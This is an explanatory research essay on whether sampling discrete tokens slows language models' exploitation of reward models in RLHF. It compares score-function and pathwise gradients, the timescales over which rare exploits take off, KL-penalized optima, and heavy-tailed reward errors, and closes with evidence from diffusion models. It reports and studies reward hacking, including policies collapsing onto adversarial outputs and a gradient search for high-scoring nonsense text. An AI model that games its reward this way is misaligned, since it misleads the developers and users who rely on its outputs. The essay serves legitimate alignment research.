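# Does sampling discrete tokens slow the exploitation of reward models in language model fine-tuning?

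## The question, and what "slower" could mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes language models to give responses that people prefer. Developers first train a second network, the reward model, to predict human preferences, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. The reward model is imperfect, and training for a higher score tends to exploit its errors. Past some point, the scores keep rising while the responses stop improving or get worse. Researchers call this overoptimization, or more loosely reward hacking.

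Anyone who has a reward model's weights can compute how a small change to its input would change its score. Standard RLHF doesn't use this information. It samples whole responses, made of discrete units called tokens, and uses only each response's score. The samples also tend to look like ordinary text. These facts may keep training from finding the reward model's errors, at least for a while. Whether they do, and by how much, depends partly on how we measure the delay.

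### From preferences to updates

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response. The language model being trained is called the policy. It usually starts as a pretrained model that developers have tuned on examples of good responses.

People then compare responses. In the early experiments behind OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), labellers looked at four continuations of the same text and picked the best. Five thousand such choices sufficed for tasks about style, and summarization took 60,000. Developers fit the reward model to these choices. It is typically a language model with a new output layer that gives one number per response. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, write the standard loss for a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_\ell$ as

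$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_\ell)\big),$$

where $R$ is the score and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred response pulls ahead. Only the difference between two scores matters, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself.

The reward model then replaces the labellers. In *on learning to summarize* (2020), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist describes having wondered how reinforcement learning, which needs many trials, could work with human data at all. Nostalgebraist's answer was this substitution, because the reward model is much faster to query than people are. Each training step samples responses to a batch of prompts, scores them, and changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO are algorithms for making that change.

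Most versions also charge the policy for drifting. They maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

the average score minus a penalty on the KL divergence between the policy $\pi$ and the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, with $\beta$ setting the price. KL divergence measures, in units called nats, how far one probability distribution has moved from another. A policy that confined itself to one twentieth of the starting model's responses, by probability, and kept their relative proportions would sit $\ln 20$, or about 3 nats, away.

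Best-of-n is a simpler way to use a reward model and involves no training. It draws n responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest score. Its divergence from the starting model is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. The number of responses needed grows roughly exponentially with the divergence, and the method can only return responses that the starting model could already write.

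The score is a proxy for the gold reward, which in deployment means human judgement. Because human judgement is expensive to collect, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced it with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. They used this model to label comparisons and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, which let them measure both proxy and gold reward throughout training. An exploit is a kind of response that the proxy scores above its real worth. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training data, so a reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well beyond the point where length helps. Overoptimization is any further gain in proxy reward while gold reward stays flat or falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which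 gold reward has to fall.

### Why a sampled token stops the gradient

A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. *GRADE* (Nel, 2026), a paper on passing reward gradients into language models, uses a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. To write a response, the policy computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Both models represent each input token by an embedding, a long vector of numbers looked up in a table.

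The reward model's score varies smoothly with the token embeddings. Its derivative with respect to them, the input gradient, gives the direction to move the embedding at each position to raise the score. Training the policy with this gradient requires propagating it back to the policy's parameters, but the sampled token doesn't vary smoothly with those parameters. Suppose the policy gives the token "good" a 30% chance, and a small parameter change makes it 31%. For the same random draw, the sampled token nearly always stays the same, but occasionally it changes to a different one. Its derivative with respect to the parameters is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the points where the token changes.

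Score-function methods go around the break:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\,|\,x)\,].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters. Each update samples a response, finds the parameter change that would make that response more probable, and moves the parameters in that direction in proportion to the response's reward. Implementations subtract an average from the reward first, so that below-average responses become less probable. REINFORCE uses this formula almost unchanged, and PPO and GRPO add methods for stabilizing it. The reward enters the formula only as a number, so it could also come from a person or a spell-checker.

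Pathwise methods mend the break by making the output smooth:

$$\nabla_\theta\, r\big(x,\, \tilde{y}(\theta, \epsilon)\big).$$

All the randomness comes from the noise $\epsilon$, which is drawn beforehand, and $\tilde{y}$ is a sequence of soft tokens. A soft token is a weighted mixture of embeddings, say 0.7 of "good", 0.2 of "fine" and 0.1 of "great". The weights change smoothly with the policy's probabilities, so the reward model's gradient can pass through them, but the mixture doesn't correspond to any real token. A variant called the straight-through estimator computes the score using the real token with the largest weight, then computes the gradient as if the mixture had been used. Both methods require the policy and the reward model to share a vocabulary, since a mixture of one model's tokens has no meaning in another model's embedding table.

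Sampling yields only the score of the whole response. The pathwise gradient also estimates, for each candidate token in the mixture at a given position, how the score would have changed if that token had been there instead. Nel keeps 256 candidates per position and generates up to 64 tokens, so a full-length response comes with about 16,000 such estimates, which the ordinary procedure discards. The estimates are extrapolated from slopes, and the jump from one word to another may be far too large for a slope to predict well.

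### The argument for protection

No one seems to have set out the whole argument that sampling protects a reward model. Its parts appear in remarks, mostly complaints, that people made for other purposes.

Gwern comes closest, in *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, which describes experiments from late 2019 and early 2020. Gwern adapted OpenAI's code to folk tunes written in a text notation, rated about 7,400 pairs of them, and ran PPO against the resulting reward model about 23 times. Runs took up to a day, and if left to continue they collapsed, typically into a single adversarial sample such as the same note repeated for bar after bar. Gwern found it wasteful to build a differentiable model of human taste and then treat it as a black box, and proposed dropping the policy and improving the tunes directly by gradient ascent on their embeddings. Gwern thought this could be a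 lot faster, but that it might also find adversarial samples, and several at once where PPO found one.

The complaint can also be a safety argument, because whatever makes PPO slow at finding good tunes also makes it slow at finding bad ones that the reward model scores highly. Nobody seems to have measured the difference at the time. In the comments under *on learning to summarize*, one reader wrote that the idea had occasionally come up at CHAI, an AI safety research centre at Berkeley, but that as far as they knew no one there had pursued it.

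The argument rests on three claims, and each can fail without the others.

*The policy never receives the input gradient.* This is true of PPO and GRPO. Nel treats it as a handicap that limits how efficiently training can proceed. Withholding the gradient protects against exploitation only if the gradient is a much better guide to exploits than the many scored samples a training run produces. Gwern's runs give reason to doubt that protection, since exploits emerged without the gradient. But the runs are weak evidence about modern systems because the reward model was small and Gwern suspected that it had too few ratings to learn from.

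*The reward model only scores real tokens.* It was trained on real text, so there is no reason to expect its scores to be meaningful for the many embedding vectors that match no token. An optimizer that could use those vectors might find extremely high scores. Gwern raised the practical concern that an optimized embedding may not convert back into sensible symbols. Relatedly, Bukharin and colleagues observe that the discrete nature of language makes adversarial attacks harder on language models than on image or speech models.

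The claim helps only to the extent that the worst errors occur on inputs that don't correspond to real tokens, and many occur on real tokens. The same researchers report that leading reward models gave high scores to responses without punctuation and to responses with random text in the middle, which they found using a policy that sampled ordinary tokens.

*Training can only reinforce responses that the policy already produces.* During RLHF, the reward model scores only samples from the current policy, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. Training therefore can't reward an exploit until the policy samples it. If the policy starts out writing ordinary text, training should stay near the data manifold, the region of texts that resemble what the policy and the reward model were trained on, where the reward model is most reliable.

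Razin and colleagues also prove that training is slow when a reward model assigns similar scores to the responses a policy is likely to give. The time needed for a fixed gain in reward grows at least as fast as the variance of those scores to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the lower bound on the time tenfold. An exploit that the policy would write once in a billion responses adds almost nothing to that variance. The proof assumes exact gradients of the average reward, so training would be slow even without sampling noise. But the bound applies to the true reward as well as the proxy, so it limits learning in general, not exploitation in particular.

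OpenAI's summarization experiment suggests that fine-tuning can make a behaviour dominant even if the model only occasionally showed it beforehand. Before fine-tuning, about 8% of the sentences in the model's summaries of news articles were copied from the article. Afterwards, 97.5% were. Copied sentences were accurate and labellers rewarded accuracy, so training reinforced copying. The researchers did not want this result, but it is debatable whether it was an exploit, since the labellers did prefer copies and the reward model predicted that preference correctly.

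The range of responses that sampling is likely to reach also shifts during training. Gao and colleagues note that best-of-n searches near the starting model, whereas each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy produced by the previous step. A response that the model would almost never sample at step 1 may be common by step 1,000. The KL penalty limits this shift, but developers choose whether to use it and it doesn't depend on tokens being discrete, so its effects should not be credited to sampling. Staying close to natural language is also little guarantee of good output. A bug at OpenAI once reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, and after training overnight the model wrote fluent text of the kind its labellers had been told to rate lowest.

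Different methods keep different parts of this protection, which is what makes it possible to test the parts separately.

| Method | Input gradient reaches the policy? | What the reward model scores | Where responses come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | No | Real tokens | The starting model |
| REINFORCE, PPO, GRPO | No | Real tokens | The current policy |
| Straight-through estimator | Yes | Real tokens | The current policy, with a push towards tokens it did not draw |
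| Soft tokens | Yes | Mixtures of embeddings | The current policy's mixtures |
| Gradient ascent on embeddings | Yes | Any vector at all | Wherever the gradient leads |

If the straight-through estimator led to exploits much sooner than PPO with the same reward model and KL penalty, the likely reason would be that PPO gets no gradient through the reward model, since it scores real tokens in both cases. If exploits appeared only with soft tokens or free embeddings, we would suspect that the cause was inputs that no text can produce.

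### Slow by which measure?

"Slower" needs a unit, and researchers have used at least three.

The most obvious meaning of "slower" is less exploitation per training step, or per query to the reward model. Bukharin and colleagues call the time until reward hacking sets in the only known reliable way to quantify a reward model's robustness. When they trained reward models on adversarial examples, RLHF could run for three times as many steps without visible hacking. In Gwern's project, early runs diverged within about 3,000 iterations, but as ratings accumulated, some lasted until 9,000. Both comparisons hold the optimizer fixed and change the reward model. Testing the effect of discrete sampling requires holding the reward model fixed and changing the optimizer, and steps of two different methods may not be comparable.

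"Slower" could mean less exploitation per nat of KL divergence from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning is slower than best-of-n by this measure, both at improving gold reward and at degrading it. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, likewise notes that PPO uses much more KL than best-of-n, and adds that a higher KL penalty can mean more training steps to reach a given divergence. But Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare optimizers. A large divergence can be harmless if it comes from changes unrelated to reward, and a very small, targeted change can greatly alter a policy's behaviour.

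The remaining measure is exploitation per unit of proxy reward gained, or how much gold reward the policy gains or loses for a given rise in the proxy score. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked fairly similar when plotted this way, even though the two methods used very different amounts of KL. A method can exploit the reward model slowly per step or per nat and still be no safer by this measure.

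A hypothetical pair of runs shows how the three can conflict. Both start from the same policy and use the same reward model and prompts. One samples tokens and uses score-function gradients, while the other receives the reward model's gradient through a straight-through estimator. Suppose the gold reward is the same in both runs whenever the proxy reward is the same.

| Proxy reward | Gold reward, either run | Sampling run | Gradient run |
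|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 400 steps, 4 nats | 40 steps, 6 nats |
| 2 | 1.0 (the peak) | 1,500 steps, 12 nats | 150 steps, 18 nats |
| 3 | 0.6 | 4,000 steps, 30 nats | 400 steps, 45 nats |

The sampling run overoptimizes ten times more slowly per step than the gradient run, but faster per nat, because its gold reward peaks after 12 nats and the gradient run's peaks after 18. The two runs do not differ per unit of proxy reward. They would if the gradient run had a gold reward of, say, 0.2 when its proxy reward reached 2. The gradient run would then have found worse exploits for the same proxy reward, and sampling would have protected the policy in a way that training for more steps could not undo.

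In the table as it stands, the developer's result depends on when training stops. After 400 steps, the sampling run has a gold reward of 0.7 and is still improving, while the gradient run has passed its peak and fallen to 0.6. If training instead stops when the proxy reward reaches 3, both runs end up equally bad, but the sampling run takes ten times as many steps to get there.

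## What theory predicts about speed and about the end point

The runs in that table were invented. For real runs, we can use algebra to predict fairly definitely where training ends up, and less definitely how fast it gets there.

### One token, two gradients

Suppose the policy writes only one token. It computes a number $z_k$, called a logit, for each token $k$ in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Raising $z_k$ a little increases $p_k$ at the rate $p_k(1-p_k)$ and decreases every other $p_j$ at the rate $p_j p_k$. If token $k$ earns reward $r_k$, the average reward changes at the rate

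$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_k}\sum_j p_j r_j = p_k(1-p_k)\,r_k-\sum_{j\ne k}p_k p_j r_j = p_k\Big(r_k-\sum_j p_j r_j\Big).$$

The term in brackets is the token's advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's current average reward. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) starts from this formula to work out how fast such training converges.

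Now give the reward model a soft token instead, the mixture $\tilde e=\sum_j p_j e_j$ of the token embeddings $e_j$. Let $g_j$ be the dot product of the input gradient at $\tilde e$ with $e_j$. The probabilities respond to the logits exactly as before, so

$$\frac{\partial R(\tilde e)}{\partial z_k} = p_k\Big(g_k-\sum_j p_j g_j\Big).$$

This is the same formula with $g$ in place of $r$. Both gradients contain the factor $p_k$, so both barely change the logit of a token that has very low probability under the policy. This is a reason to doubt that the input gradient would lead training directly to rare exploits.

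Finding $r_k$ requires running the reward model on token $k$, whereas a single backward pass gives $g_k$ for every token in the vocabulary. But these values are extrapolated from slopes, so $g_k-g_j$ only approximates $r_k-r_j$. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) proved in *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* that the straight-through estimator uses the same kind of approximation. On average, it equals the exact gradient with each true difference in reward replaced by the slope at token $j$ times the step from $j$ to $k$. They also derived a more accurate estimator that averages the slopes at both tokens.

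Suppose the policy is choosing between three words, and the reward model scores one of them, "guaranteed", far too high.

| Token | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Gradient on its logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.900 | 1.0 | −0.024 | −0.0214 |
| great | 0.099 | 1.2 | 0.176 | 0.0174 |
| guaranteed | 0.001 | 5.0 | 3.976 | 0.0040 |

The advantage of "guaranteed" is more than 20 times that of "great", but its logit rises less than a quarter as fast.

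Those gradients are exact, but a score-function method has to estimate them from samples. Its estimates are right on average but vary widely between batches, because a batch of 100 samples has only a 9.5% chance of containing "guaranteed" ($1-0.999^{100}$). When the word is missing, the estimated gradient on its logit is practically zero. When it appears once, the estimate is about 0.04, ten times too large.

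The pathwise method produces an estimate for "guaranteed" on every update. If the slope predicted the rewards perfectly, each estimate would be 0.0040. If the slope predicted a reward of 0.5 for that word instead of 5, each estimate would be about −0.0005, and training would steadily push the policy away from the exploit. A larger batch would reduce sampling noise but not this error.

Nel's version adds random noise to the logits before mixing, so the weights vary from draw to draw. A rare token usually gets almost no weight and occasionally gets a lot. A temperature controls how close the mixture comes to a single token. Nel notes that lowering the temperature reduces the gradient's bias but increases its variance, so a method can't have both the full benefit of smoothness and faithful scores for real text.

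For longer responses, the pathwise gradient contains far more numbers than the single score from sampling. Without Nel's memory-saving cut to 256 candidates per position, it would contain about two million derivatives for a 64-token response. These derivatives aren't independent, since they all follow from the input gradient, which has 160,000 numbers if an embedding has 2,500. Many also concern words that would make no sense in that position. Still, they indicate which words in the response matter, which a single score can't do.

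### How long a rare exploit takes

The same algebra applies to whole responses if each possible response has its own logit. Researchers call this a tabular policy. Suppose that one response is an exploit with starting probability $p_0$, and that the reward model scores it $\Delta$ above all the others, which tie. Suppose also that training uses exact gradients and very small steps. This idealization is called gradient flow, and time in it means the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. While the exploit is rare, its probability $p$ follows

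$$\frac{dp}{dt}\approx c\,\Delta\,p^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{1}{p(t)}\approx\frac{1}{p_0}-c\,\Delta\,t.$$

Here $c$ is between 1 and 2, depending on how many other responses share the remaining probability. One factor of $p$ comes from the gradient, and the other arises because raising a logit increases a small probability only in proportion to its size. The exploit's probability rises sharply as the right-hand side approaches zero, at about $t=1/(c\Delta p_0)$.

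With $\Delta=5$, an exploit that starts with a probability of one in a thousand takes off after 100 to 200 units of time, and one that starts at one in a million takes off after 100,000 to 200,000. The first doubling of the probability takes half of that time, and a tenfold increase takes nine tenths of it. A developer who read a few thousand samples a day would probably see no exploits for most of the run, and then see them in nearly all of the samples.

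Razin and colleagues proved an upper bound of the same order, $1/p_0$, for a response that the reward model scores far enough above the rest. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved another in a similar setting in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*.

The delay comes from the softmax, not from sampling, since this calculation involves no sampling. With 512 samples per step, a one-in-a-million exploit turns up about once every 2,000 steps. Each time, the update raises its logit sharply, and if the learning rate is small, these rare updates add up to roughly what the exact gradient would give. Sampling makes the growth uneven but does not, on average, delay it much. A pathwise gradient with perfectly accurate slopes would follow the same curve, because it contains the same factor of $p$.

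The input gradient could still speed up training by being less noisy, since noise limits how large a learning rate training can tolerate. A score-function method credits every token in a response with the whole response's score, so variation from the other 63 tokens obscures the effect of any one token. The pathwise gradient separates the effects of individual tokens. Nel states as a proposition that the pathwise gradient never has more variance than the score-function one. I would not rely on this proposition, because its proof is a sketch that argues largely by analogy, and plain soft tokens gave much noisier gradients than REINFORCE in Nel's own training runs.

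The optimizer also matters. Adam, the usual choice, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of that parameter's gradient. If every response had its own logit, a tiny but steady pathwise gradient would then produce full-sized steps, while a gradient that stays at zero for 2,000 steps and then jumps would not. Language models share their parameters among all responses, so it is unclear how much of the pathwise gradient's advantage would remain. The long wait also depends on the learning algorithm. Natural policy gradient corrects for the softmax's flat regions, so the wait grows only with the logarithm of $1/p_0$. For the one-in-a-million exploit, that means about 3 units of time instead of 100,000. But Razin and colleagues point out that this method requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter in the model, which is impractical for language models.

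Good responses can also slow the growth of an exploit. In the three-word example, the logit of "great" rises more than four times as fast as that of "guaranteed", so at first the exploit becomes less likely relative to a modest improvement. Shang and colleagues proved that this effect can stall training. In their setting, one response has the highest reward, a likelier one has a mediocre reward, and all the others score below the policy's starting average. If the best response is rare enough, the policy first concentrates on the mediocre one, and moving away from it takes time of at least order $p_0^{-14/13}$. For a starting probability of one in a million, changing the exponent from $-1$ to $-14/13$ multiplies the time by about 3, ignoring constants. They were studying good responses that training fails to reach, but the same mathematics applies if the top-scoring response is an exploit.

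The analysis so far treats responses as unrelated, but in real policies they are related. Shang and colleagues also analysed policies in which responses share features, so that a response's logit changes partly because of its own samples and partly because of samples of similar responses. A policy that has never written ten exclamation marks in a row can become more likely to do so because responses with one or two scored well. The policy can therefore move toward extreme text without an input gradient.

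They proved a limited guarantee for this case. If the proxy and the true reward differ only on responses that are improbable at the start, training on either gives nearly the same policy for a short time. For errors of size 1 on responses with a total probability of one in a million, features of length 1, and a tolerance of 5% between the two policies, the guarantee lasts about 1.15 units of time. The tabular calculation puts the takeoff of an exploit with an advantage of 1 at 500,000 units or later. Part of the gap is probably due to a loose bound in the proof, but part of it reflects how much faster a rare response can become likely when training that favors similar responses also raises its probability.

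Some kinds of exploit are already common before training starts. About half of a policy's responses are longer than its median response, so if the reward model overrates length, the exploit starts with a probability of about one half and $1/p_0$ is about 2. The theory therefore predicts almost no delay for ordinary habits that the reward model overrates, but a long delay for strange strings.

### Reward models that barely separate likely responses

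The slow training that follows when likely responses all score alike comes from a limit on the size of the gradient. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that for any prompt $x$

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma\,\sigma^{2/3},$$

where $V(x)$ is the average reward, $L$ is the length of the response, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the logits react to the parameters, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's own responses. When $\sigma$ is close to zero, so is the gradient, even if much better responses exist.

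Unlike the tabular calculation, this bound holds for any language model that writes one token at a time and uses a softmax. If the only source of variation in the scores is an exploit with a probability of one in a million and an advantage of 1, then $\sigma$ is about 0.001 and $\sigma^{2/3}$ is 0.01. That is far larger than the tabular gradient, which is on the order of one in a million, but the bound does show that sharing parameters can't turn a lone, rare exploit into a large gradient.

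The researchers proved a similar result for PPO. Adam doesn't solve the problem, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so prompts with little spread still contribute almost nothing relative to other prompts. In their PPO experiments, three of seven text-generation datasets contained many prompts for which the starting model's responses all scored badly, and training barely improved those scores. On two of those datasets, the correlation between a prompt's initial spread and the change in its reward was 0.48 and 0.46. Under supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, it was 0.05 and 0.16.

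In the later paper, whose lower bound on training time builds on this result, Razin and colleagues directly tested the effect of the reward model. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data and made a sixth by compressing the gold reward's scores without changing their order. The sixth ranked every pair of responses correctly, but its scores varied least, with a variance of 0.11 against 0.31 to 0.63 for the others. They used each one to train the same 2.8-billion-parameter policy. After one pass through the prompts, the correlation between a reward model's variance and the rise in its own score was 0.98, and the perfectly accurate model improved gold reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes, training on a proxy raised gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, gold reward leveled off sooner under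 a proxy than under the gold reward, and could then fall.

These runs all used the same sampled estimator, so the differences in speed came from the reward models alone. The scale of the scores also matters, because multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100 and weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward. A fair comparison of score-function and pathwise gradients therefore has to keep the scale fixed.

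### Where training ends

Without a KL penalty, the policy with the highest average proxy reward always gives the response that the reward model scores highest. If that response is an exploit, successful training ends with the policy always giving the exploit. Mei and colleagues proved that training with exact gradients converges to this policy in the tabular case, with the remaining gap in reward shrinking in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of updates. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) shows that training with sampled gradients also converges to the best choice with probability 1, at any constant learning rate, for a fixed set of choices and under some conditions on the rewards and features.

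These theorems rule out sampling as a permanent protection, but they are of little use for predicting practical runs because their guarantees can take far more steps than anyone trains for. For $K$ equally likely choices, Mei and colleagues guarantee a gap of at most $5K^2/t$ after $t$ steps. With a vocabulary of 32,000, that bound falls below 0.1 only after about 50 billion steps, even for a single token.

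With a KL penalty, the best policy has an explicit formula:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. Substituting the formula into the objective from the previous section turns it into

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

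The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The second is a KL divergence with a minus sign, so it is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when $\pi=\pi^*$. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this result to statistical physics and to work in control theory from the 2000s, and notes that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

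This formula does not depend on how a method estimates its gradient. If an exploit starts with a probability of one in a million and scores 5 above all other responses, which tie with each other, its share of the best policy's output depends only on $\beta$.

| $\beta$ | Factor by which the exploit's odds grow, $e^{5/\beta}$ | Exploit's share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148 | 0.00015 |
| 0.5 | 22,000 | 0.02 |
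| 0.36 | 1.1 million | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 17 million | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | $5\times10^{21}$ | almost exactly 1 |

The switch happens over a narrow range of $\beta$. A policy that always gave the exploit would have a KL divergence of $\ln 10^6$, or 13.8 nats, from the starting model. Its penalty would be $13.8\beta$ and its gain in reward would be 5, so the two balance at $\beta=0.36$.

At $\beta=1$ the exploit stays rare however long training continues, as it would under exact pathwise training on the same objective. At $\beta=0.1$ the exploit eventually takes over, and sampling can only affect when this happens. The penalty does little to delay the exploit's initial rise, because its gradient is zero at the starting model and grows only as the policy moves away. A sampled run at $\beta=0.1$ that stops early may look as safe as a run at $\beta=1$.

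Methods used in practice don't all lead to this optimum. Soft tokens change the objective, because the reward model scores mixtures of tokens, and the best mixture may score higher than any text. With the straight-through estimator, the reward model scores real tokens, but the gradient is biased, so training can converge to a different policy. Even an unbiased method can only reach policies that the network can represent. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that mark each response as valid or invalid, and argues that when the ideal policy can't be reached, a small $\beta$ drives training towards a policy that repeats a few valid responses. Many such collapsed policies may score almost equally well on the objective, and the one that training finds could well depend on the estimator.

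Some developers also drop the KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large reasoning training runs that succeeded without one, though at least one of them used rule-based rewards, which are harder to exploit than a learned reward model. The paper also notes that a KL penalty limits how far the policy can follow a faulty proxy but does not correct the proxy.

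### When a few errors are enormous

The table assumed an exploit with an advantage of 5, but the KL penalty can fail altogether if a reward model's errors have no practical upper limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true value of a response and $X$ is the reward model's error. It calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential.

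They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. The construction takes the responses that score above some threshold $t$ and raises their total probability to about $1/t$. With a higher threshold, the same gain in average reward requires less KL divergence. For example, suppose the probability of a score above $t$ is $t^{-3}$. Raising the probability of scores above 100 from one in a million to 1% increases the average score by about 1.5, with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. Raising the probability of scores above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in 10,000 gives the same increase with a KL divergence of only 0.002 nats.

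If the true value $V$ is light-tailed, a policy so close to the starting model can't have raised $V$ by much. All the gain in proxy reward is then error. The researchers call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The proof requires the reward to depend only on the finished text, as it does in RLHF, but doesn't require the error to be independent of $V$.

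They also prove a more reassuring theorem under stronger assumptions. If the error and the true value are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true value has no upper limit, then the best policy's true value grows without bound as $\beta$ falls towards zero. Without independence, this can fail. In one of their counterexamples, the error averages zero at every level of quality, but it is large for middling responses and absent for very good and very bad ones. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from middling responses with large positive errors, so selecting for high scores yields no improvement. Kwa and colleagues think independence fails in practice, and they suggest that this is why Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall with reward models whose errors may well have been light-tailed.

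They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, including Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. Because sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also ran a search that uses the input gradient to choose which tokens to swap. After 1,000 rounds, its best text scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model's ordinary output. The chat model's probability of writing that text is about $e^{-1340}$. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would be 13 nats from the chat model and would gain about 0.02 in reward.

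With these numbers, the formula for the best policy implies that the adversarial text would displace ordinary responses only if $\beta$ were below about 0.0014. The tabular calculation implies that sampled training would never find that text. So the exploits this search can find may have little in common with those RLHF leads to. The evidence is limited to two fairly small reward models and one search method, and a stronger search might find much higher scores.

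Even with heavy-tailed errors, the exploits that need the least KL divergence would be very slow to learn. In the $t^{-3}$ example, responses scoring above $t$ have a total probability of $t^{-3}$ and an advantage of roughly $t$, so the takeoff time grows at least as fast as $t^2$. It is on the order of thousands of units for scores above 100 and tens of millions for scores above 10,000. Kwa and colleagues also note that their catastrophic policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

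Penalizing Rényi divergence instead of KL divergence would remove the loophole. Rényi divergence puts more weight on responses whose probability has risen by a large factor. In the example above, moving the threshold from 100 to 10,000 cuts the KL divergence from 0.08 to 0.002 nats but raises the Rényi divergence of order 2 from 4.6 to 9.2. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes this replacement and proves that a limit on Rényi divergence keeps the average reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. In the paper's experiments, the Rényi penalty kept proxy and gold reward closer together than the KL penalty did.

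### What only experiments can settle

None of these results predicts how accurately a real reward model's slopes estimate the change in score when one word replaces another. Inaccurate slopes could cause pathwise training to miss exploits that sampling would have found, or to move toward high scores that no text achieves. If the slopes are accurate, the speed-up depends on how much less noisy the gradient is and how much larger a learning rate that allows, and both have to be measured.

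The theory also predicts almost nothing about how much gold reward a policy loses for a given proxy score. Two methods with the same optimum can pass through quite different policies before reaching it. Razin and colleagues note that developers usually train for only a few passes through the prompts because gold reward may start to fall, so most policies that people use have not reached the optimum.

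## Evidence from image models, where both kinds of gradient can be used

Researchers have measured some of this for image generators, which developers can train with or without the reward model's gradient. Most of these generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step, typically over 50 steps. At each step, a network takes the noisy image $x_t$ and the prompt and computes the mean of a normal distribution, from which the sampler draws the slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$. The finished image $x_0$ is an array of numbers that can vary continuously. If the random noise stays the same, a small change to the network's parameters changes the image slightly, so the reward model's gradient can pass back through the image to the parameters. This requires no equivalent of a soft token, so the reward model scores the actual image.

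### Two ways to train the same generator

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), a score-function method that doesn't use the reward model's gradient. DDPO treats each denoising step as an action, much as RLHF treats each token.

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) instead introduces DRaFT, which differentiates the score through the sampling steps. AlignProp works similarly. ReFL stops sampling at a randomly chosen late step, predicts the finished image directly from that step and differentiates the score of that prediction.

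If both methods use the same random sampling process and the pathwise method differentiates through all of it, their estimates agree on average and differ only in how noisy they are. For example, suppose the reward is roughly linear near the current image, with gradient $s$ in $d$ dimensions, and the sampler adds normal noise to the image once. The score-function estimate from one sample, after subtracting the reward of the unperturbed image, has a mean squared error of $(d+1)\|s\|^2$, while the pathwise estimate has no error. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has $d=12{,}288$, so the typical error of the single-sample score-function estimate is about 110 times as long as the gradient. Averaging many samples reduces this error, and training doesn't need to get every pixel right, so the pathwise method's advantage should be smaller in practice than in this calculation.

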